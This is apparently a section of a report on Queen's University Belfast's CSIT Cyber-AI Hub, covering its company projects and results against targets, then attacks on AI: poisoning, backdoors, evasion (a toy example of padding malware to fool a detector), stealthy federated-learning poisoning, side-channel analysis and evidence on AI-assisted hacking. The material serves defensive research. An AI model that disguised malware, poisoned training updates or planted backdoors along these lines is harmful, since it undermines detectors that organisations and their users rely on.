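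Skurio went into administration in March 2024, for reasons unconnected with the Hub. Queen's continued parts of the work for six weeks with the security company Rapid7 and completed a proof of concept. According to DSIT, which doesn't name the paper, a paper on it was accepted for FLLM2025, a conference on language models held in Vienna in November 2025. This is probably *Small Models, Big Impact: Rethinking Scale of LLMs in Cybersecurity*, a five-page paper by Balder Villagomez and Barry Devereux, which dblp lists in the conference proceedings. The title fits, and the only paper in the proceedings with ransomware in its title uses hardware measurements instead of a language model.

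### Anomaly detection in clouds, data centres and factories

Boston-based Rapid7 employs about 500 people in Belfast. In May 2024 it announced its first Hub project, on cloud security (Rapid7, 2024). Companies store files in "buckets", folders on rented servers, and sometimes leave one open to the public by mistake. The researchers wanted to use AI to identify which open buckets held sensitive data, such as customer records.

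The work ended in early 2025 without fully proving the original hypothesis, but the team developed a technique for detecting anomalies. Rapid7 is protecting the technique as intellectual property and considering it for its cloud products. The company believes the technique could rival Amazon GuardDuty, which monitors Amazon's cloud for suspicious activity, but DSIT cites no test comparing the two.

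Nvidia's project had the more basic problem of matching the times in different records. It aimed to reduce the computing power needed for AI-based security in data centres, as well as the number of false positives and missed attacks. One way to do this is to combine network traffic with event logs, which record logins, program starts and other activity on computers. A login from an unusual address or a large outgoing transfer may be innocent on its own, but a transfer two seconds after such a login deserves attention. If the clocks used for the two recordings differ by a minute, the combined data won't show that sequence, and a model trained on them can learn the wrong one.

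The team could not obtain good data with matching times. The commercial tools it used to collect traffic and logs were inadequate, so it tried to generate data through Capture the Flag hacking contests, but this was inefficient. Then Nvidia's project lead left, and the company decided not to continue in the short term. CSIT still thinks the idea has potential and wants to try other collection tools. According to Steer Economic Development, smaller partners lacked both data and computing power. Queen's responded by investing in test facilities and later used part of the budget to buy its own cluster of graphics processors instead of renting capacity.

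Controlsoft joined in March 2025 with a project on industrial control systems, a subject of CSIT's early work. The project concerns advanced persistent threats, which are skilled attackers who stay hidden in a system for a long time. The plan is to train a model of an industrial system's normal behaviour, then test whether it detects the behaviour of known groups of such attackers.

Unlike the hand-written rules of the 2014 substation detector, a learned model might flag a valid command that came at an odd time or after an unusual series of readings. But it would also have to avoid flagging maintenance, repairs and other rare but harmless events, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. By autumn 2025 the team had built a small test system and was copying a panel that monitors a site's essential power supply, but it had not yet finished its first model.

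### Rapid7's alert triage

Alert triage means sorting security alerts by urgency so that analysts see the serious ones first. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe analysts worn down by the number of harmless alerts. They add that the problem is worse for firms that monitor other companies' networks, because their analysts switch between clients and know little about how each business works. Rapid7 sells such a service, and its second Hub project is meant to support it.

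Rapid7's *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025) cites a survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, leaving about 1,480 that they read. Suppose 20 of the day's alerts are genuine. Analysts who picked alerts at random would find six or seven of them. If a model put 19 of the 20 among the alerts they read, the same analysts would find nearly three times as many without any improvement to the detectors.

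Developers usually train such a model on past alerts that analysts have marked as genuine or harmless. It then estimates how likely each new alert is to be genuine. The model will repeat the analysts' habitual mistakes, and it may rank a new kind of attack low because the training data contained nothing like it. Ranking alerts is safer than closing them automatically, since an analyst who has time can still check the low-ranked ones.

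The 99.93% in the title is Rapid7's figure for a product it already sold, and the Hub team had not yet started work on triage. The figure is also easy to overrate. If one alert in 2,000 is genuine, a program that calls every alert harmless is right 99.95% of the time. Rare attacks distorted the detectors' scores for the same reason. A buyer would need to know how many alerts about genuine attacks the product wrongly closes.

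The triage project replaced a planned study of who has access to what in cloud systems, which Rapid7 cancelled in late 2024 when its strategy changed. CSIT's researchers had their first training session on Rapid7's triage system at the end of June 2025. At the time of DSIT's evaluation, they were still learning how the system worked and had not yet started research in earnest. The project was due to finish in February 2026.

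Getting training data may again be difficult. When the partnership began in 2024, Engineers Ireland reported that the partners would never share or use customer data. Yet the most useful training data for a triage model are real alerts from customers' networks and the analysts' decisions about them. DSIT expects that CSIT and Rapid7 will need a new protocol because the project is sensitive.

### The other four companies

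Thales is working with CSIT on ways to verify that machine-learning models are trustworthy enough for safety-critical uses. Angoka is looking for the combination of device characteristics that gives the most unpredictable digital fingerprint, and so the hardest to forge. Ampliphae built an application that divides a 5G mobile network into separate virtual networks, at first only to test the security of machine learning. Cynalytica was to study malware in industrial control systems but left in 2024 without fully taking part.

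### Results against targets

Steer Economic Development did its fieldwork for the latest evaluation between April and September 2025, and DSIT published the results on 11 March 2026.

| Target | Position in autumn 2025 | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Eight completed company projects | Five active; four of the eight original companies had left | An insolvency, a takeover and changes of staff or strategy |
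| Five prototypes or other useful technologies | Three | Current projects should each deliver one more |
| 15 PhD graduates | 13 at most | Two students withdrew, one of them for a career in the local industry |
| 40 master's graduates | About 40 recruited, over four years of entry instead of two | Recruitment was slower than planned |
| 150 jobs | No measurable direct job creation from Hub projects | Projects started late and the sector's growth has slowed |

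DSIT attributes the departures largely to factors outside the project teams' control. This explanation is convincing for Skurio, which became insolvent, and for Ampliphae, whose team and technology the security company Arqit acquired in May 2025, but less convincing for Cynalytica. DSIT also suggests that some companies may not have been committed enough to continue after a late contract or the loss of a project lead. Replacements are scarce because a partner must have premises in Northern Ireland and be able to do research at this level.

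DSIT describes the three prototypes inconsistently. In one place it calls all three minimum viable products, and in another it credits two minimum viable products and a proof of concept to companies that had left. Its project-by-project list is more specific and probably right. It gives one minimum viable product from Ampliphae, one from Rapid7 (which has not left) and a proof of concept from Skurio. Both minimum viable products were by-products. Ampliphae's began as a test tool, and Rapid7's came from a project that had been looking for something else. This is quite normal in research, but no company project had yet delivered a minimum viable product of what it originally set out to build.

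The number of replacement companies is also unclear. DSIT mentions two in one passage and one in another, perhaps because a second company was still finalising its agreement.

The shortfall in PhDs was predictable. The government's business case was for 18 students, with 10% to 40% expected to drop out, but Queen's recruited 15 for a target of 15 graduates, which left no margin for dropouts. DSIT gives the number of student publications as 26 in its text and 25 in the introduction to its list, but the list has 27 entries. They cover attacks on encryption hardware, malware, network defence and mobile network security, as well as sediment in the Mekong River and antennas for 5G handsets. Three of the papers appeared between May and July 2023, before the academic year in which Queen's recruited the students, so they can hardly be results of the programme. The most cited paper had four citations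 by October 2025, which is unsurprising for such recent work.

Two partners have announced jobs. Controlsoft said in July 2025 that it would add 27 in Belfast, but it had joined the Hub only four months earlier and its project had no working model yet. The evidence of a link to the Hub is stronger for Arqit, which named the skills developed there as a significant reason for choosing Belfast. It doubled the former Ampliphae team from five to ten and was hiring three more. DSIT nevertheless reports no measurable direct job creation and calls the target of 150 jobs optimistic. Several people interviewed thought that AI coding tools had reduced demand for junior staff, which would make it harder for the programme's master's graduates to find work.

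The most favourable evidence comes from the case studies of Pytilia and Rapid7. Each is based on interviews with two company representatives and the project's two lead academics, all of whom had a stake in its success. Rapid7 reported that the partnership had helped it win a deal worth several million pounds with a UK customer, which suggests that the association with Queen's has commercial value whether or not the research succeeds. The evaluators had planned to study Nvidia but chose Rapid7 after Nvidia withdrew, so both case studies describe projects that continued. For their next report, due in 2026, they planned to interview the companies that had left. They also planned to assess outcomes and value for money in that report and a final one in 2027.

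## AI as the attacker's tool and AI as the target

The Hub's company projects use AI to defend computers. Attackers can also use AI and attack the AI that defenders rely on. CSIT's main public documents on AI security deal with attacks on AI.

### Two definitions and a case that fits both

In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI, whatever the target. A criminal who uses a language model to write convincing emails to a firm's accounts department is carrying out an AI-enabled attack, even if the firm uses no AI. An attack on AI targets an AI model, its training data or its outputs, and the attacker need not use AI. For example, someone might put stickers on a road sign so that self-driving cars misread it.

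The definitions overlap because one concerns the attacker's tool and the other concerns the target. If an attacker uses a model to disguise malware so that a learned detector classifies it as harmless, the attack is both AI-enabled and an attack on AI. It would only be an attack on AI if the attacker made the same changes by hand, and only AI-enabled if the victim used a signature scanner instead of a learned detector.

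| | The target is not AI | The target is AI |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker works without AI | Guessing passwords | Stickers on a road sign |
| The attacker uses AI | A language model writes a fraudulent email | A model disguises malware from a learned detector |

The attacker in this case ultimately wants the data on the phone, and fooling the detector is a step towards getting it. The two labels therefore describe the steps of an attack better than the attack as a whole. They are still useful because they suggest different remedies. Making the detector harder to fool helps however the disguise was made. Keeping capable models away from criminals would slow the production of disguises but leave the detector as easy to fool as before.

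In a toy example of how a disguise can work, a simple learned detector gives an app 3 points for one feature common in malware, 2 for another and −1 for each feature typical of ordinary shopping apps. It flags any app whose total is above 0. A malicious app with both suspicious features scores 5. If its author adds five of the ordinary features, the score falls to 0 and the app passes, although it does as much harm as before.

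Real detectors combine features in more complicated ways, but CSIT's may have similar weaknesses. The 2016 Android detector relied largely on sequences typical of harmless apps, and LUCID gave weight to a packet flag that attackers can set themselves.

### The review of attacks on AI

*Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* (Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2024), a review DSIT commissioned from CSIT, covered publications from 2013 to the end of 2023. It considered only deliberate attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems, which excluded accidents, bias and the use of AI for cyber defence.

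The team used 30 search terms in two academic databases and searched Google for other documents. It kept English-language papers from leading journals and conferences, then removed duplicates and irrelevant results. From about 18,000 publications it selected 415 for analysis: 323 academic papers, 41 documents from standards bodies, 31 industry reports and 20 government documents.

The review's search terms included "poisoning attacks" and "model inversion", but none referred to language models or AI agents. The period it covered also ended only 13 months after ChatGPT's launch. The review is therefore a better guide to attacks on image classifiers and similar models than to newer problems such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read.

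It divides attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by what they damage:

| Stage | Attack | What the attacker does | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Poisoning | Alters the training data so that the model learns badly | Integrity |
| Training | Backdoor | Alters the training data so that the model errs when a secret trigger appears | Integrity |
| Use | Evasion | Changes an input so that the model misjudges it | Integrity |
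| Use | Model extraction | Builds a copy of the model from its answers | Confidentiality |
| Use | Model inversion | Reconstructs private training data from the model | Confidentiality |
| Use | Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Confidentiality |

If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, membership inference could reveal who had that disease.

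Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack they know its design and parameters, while in a black-box attack they can only send inputs and see the outputs. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that 60% of the academic papers presented white-box attacks and 25% assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with training. They call such assumptions unrealistic. That criticism is fair for a model on a company's own server, but less so for a malware detector installed on customers' phones, which an attacker can buy and take apart.

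### Defences and their limits

Martinez del Rincon and colleagues describe adversarial training as the strongest and most common defence. Developers add correctly labelled attack examples to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. In the toy example, they would include malware padded with ordinary features and label it malicious, which would teach the detector to give those features less weight. Nobody can prove that this works against disguises missing from the training data.

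Certifiable defences do come with a proof. They guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

Here f is the model, x the original input, x′ the altered one and r the largest change the guarantee covers. But models with this guarantee are less accurate on normal inputs, and even small ones take several orders of magnitude longer to train. The guarantee also does not cover changes larger than r, so a malware detector certified against four added features might still fail against five.

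The team found no defence that anyone had evaluated in real use, though a handful of studies had used realistic testbeds or simulators. Most of the academic research dealt only with images, which are easy to attack because small changes to the pixels don't break anything, whereas a program must still run after the attacker has changed it. Almost no company had reported attacks on its own deployed models. Most standards covered the design of AI systems, and few covered development, deployment or monitoring.

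The team therefore predicted that most existing defences would underperform once millions of people used the models. It recommended trials on industrial testbeds and digital twins (software copies of real systems), as well as red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The lack of real-world evidence may partly reflect the method, since the leading journals favour theory and companies can keep attacks secret. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their advice is still sound, because buyers can't rely on unpublished tests.

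Some CSIT research is on defences of this kind. On his website, Alouani, a CSIT lecturer and co-author of the review, describes Jedi, a 2023 defence against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make an image-recognition system misread a scene. Jedi uses entropy, the measure of uncertainty behind the information gain in CSIT's Android work. Adversarial patches have unusually high entropy compared with normal images, so Jedi can find and neutralise them. The researchers then attacked Jedi with patches designed to have limited entropy. These escaped detection but no longer fooled the image-recognition system. This test is more demanding than using only patches that predate the defence, although another attacker might find a better compromise between escaping detection and fooling the system.

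Alouani also lists a 2025 paper with Jeonghwan Park and Niall McLaughlin on detecting black-box attacks in progress. Black-box attackers usually have to send many slightly different inputs to find one that works, and the paper's method analyses how these queries change. This might suit a model on a company's server, where the owner sees every query, but it would be harder to apply to a detector that attackers can run on their own phones.

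### CSIT's part in LASR

The UK government launched LASR with over £8 million. Plexal's *LASR work commences* lists the other partners as the University of Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI) and Plexal, an innovation company that works with industry. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* gives its aim as countering threats "to and from AI", which covers AI as a target and as an attacker's tool. CSIT is to draw on its Cyber-AI Hub to bring companies and academics together to develop and demonstrate AI-based security technologies.

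Paul Miller, CSIT's deputy director and another co-author of the review, told Plexal that the centre regards AI security as "the emerging frontier for cyber security". He named two current lines of research. One follows from CSIT's earlier detectors and aims to make machine-learning malware detectors robust against malware designed to fool them. Miller considers this crucial for securing internet-connected household and industrial devices. The other uses formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, for AI models in autonomous vehicles. He also hoped that LASR would make the UK the place to go for such research, though this remark was promotional.

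### Poisoning in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model together without sharing their data. A server sends the current model to each phone or hospital, which trains it on its own data and returns only the changes. In the simplest version the server then averages these:

Δ = Σ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the change from device k, nₖ the number of examples on that device and n the total number of examples. The server adds Δ to the model and starts another round.

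Any participant in federated learning can send a harmful change to the model, and *Federated Learning Security*, by Martinez del Rincon and Alouani, describes a LASR project on this weakness. Suppose ten phones hold equal amounts of data. Nine send changes that would raise one of the model's parameters by about 1, and the tenth sends −20. The average is (9 − 20)/10 = −1.1, so a single phone has moved the model in the wrong direction. A server that used the median would still raise the parameter by about 1. Other methods discard the extreme values before averaging, or choose the changes closest to the rest.

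These methods work best when malicious changes look unusual. If the tenth phone sends 0.8 instead, it may pass as honest, and such small distortions can add up over many parameters and rounds. *Poisoning with A Pill*, a paper by Guo, Wang and colleagues from four universities including Queen's, points out that some of a model's parameters matter more than others. Existing attacks alter all parameters in the same way, which makes the attacks easier to detect, while many defences look only at overall statistics. An attack on a few important parameters could therefore escape notice.

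Privacy measures make detection harder still. To protect each person's data, secure aggregation lets the server compute only the combined change from all the phones. In the example, the server could compute the total of −11 but not the median, and it could not identify which phone sent −20.

Martinez del Rincon and Alouani plan a benchmark of attacks and defences for networks of many small devices, including attacks that imitate honest changes. It will measure the model's overall accuracy, how often targeted attacks succeed and what share of the changes is malicious. Overall accuracy alone would mislead, because a model with a backdoor can be right almost every time until the trigger appears. The project description gives no results yet.

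*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) examines data poisoning in O-RAN, a set of open standards for the radio part of a mobile network. These networks process so much data that it is easier for an attacker to introduce altered samples, and the damage can last a long time. Some attacks change the relationship between the inputs and the labels, while others make changes too small to notice.

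### Deep learning and leaking hardware

CSIT also studies one kind of AI-enabled attack. In papers from 2024 and 2025, its researchers used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) for side-channel analysis, the study of physical leakage from cryptographic hardware. An encryption chip keeps a secret key, but its power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it processes. A neural network can learn this relationship from recordings of a chip whose key is known, then use recordings from another chip to estimate that chip's key.

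Each recording may reveal only a little about the right value. If each makes the right value 1.1 times as likely as a wrong one, 100 independent recordings make it about 13,800 times as likely (1.1¹⁰⁰). Some methods now need far less data. In *SoK*, a review from outside CSIT, Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek (2025) report that the best can break several targets with a single recording and little manual feature selection.

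The attacker normally needs measuring equipment close to the chip, and often a similar chip to practise on. However, *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, cites research on remote attacks as well as local ones. It also cites work on stealing a machine-learning model's parameters through power measurements. If the attacker used deep learning to do this, the attack would belong in the same part of the table as the disguised malware.

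In side-channel analysis, people choose the device, take the measurements and decide what to do with the key, while the neural network does one narrow calculation. An AI agent that breaks into a network would have to find a way in, react to obstacles and plan its next steps, but it could do so remotely against many organisations at once. Progress in side-channel analysis is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous such agents are.

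CSIT's 2024 review, its description of the federated-learning project and Miller's statement do not assess how well language models or agents can hack. LASR's *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* lists the security of AI agents as a research area, but the concern is that someone may misuse or attack the agents. Evidence about how well agents can hack has to come from other organisations.

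### Outside evidence on AI-enabled attacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the UK on cyber security, considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 as nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Most successful attacks still used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and known flaws in internet-connected systems.

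Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects AI to make such methods more common. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), he expects incidents to rise because attackers can now find and exploit old vulnerabilities on a much larger scale, not because of new kinds of attack invented by AI.

A trial by the research organisation RAND found less effect on individual attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with access to AI. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with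 or without AI. The differences were generally not statistically significant.

AI may still have had an effect. If each group had 40 novices and about 30% of them succeeded, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 20 points, so the trial could miss a real gain of 18 points. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of these people needed three or more further attempts.

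The trial used models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer ones are much more capable. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on the NCSC's website, Haigh (2026) warns that this progress changes the risks for every organisation. *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, an account of the warning by the IT company fromIT, reports that one model broke into a well-protected test network on every run. This is compatible with RAND's result, which concerned novices getting advice from a chatbot rather than a model carrying out the whole attack itself.

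### Consequences for CSIT's priorities

If Horne is right, the most urgent work is on ordinary weaknesses. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's view that attackers will probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. That raises the value of the Pytilia project on ranking vulnerabilities and of monitoring industrial equipment that owners cannot update. Constantin adds that an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which the UK and EU blamed on Russia, could have cut off power to 500,000 people.

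More attacks would also change the work of security analysts. The earlier detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless flows. If malicious flows rose from 100 to 1,000 in a million, total alerts would grow by only 9%, from 10,098 to 10,980. But genuine alerts, each of which needs a response, would rise tenfold, from 99 to 990. Analysts would still have to sort through thousands of false alarms, so CSIT's work on triage and automated response would become more important than another small gain in detection.

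The case for CSIT's work on attacks against AI depends more on future threats. Its 2024 review found few public reports of attacks on deployed models, and NCSC still attributes most successful intrusions to familiar methods. But if defenders respond to faster attacks by using more machine-learning detectors and response agents, attackers will have more reason to try to fool them. By then it would be too late to start testing whether those systems can withstand such attempts.
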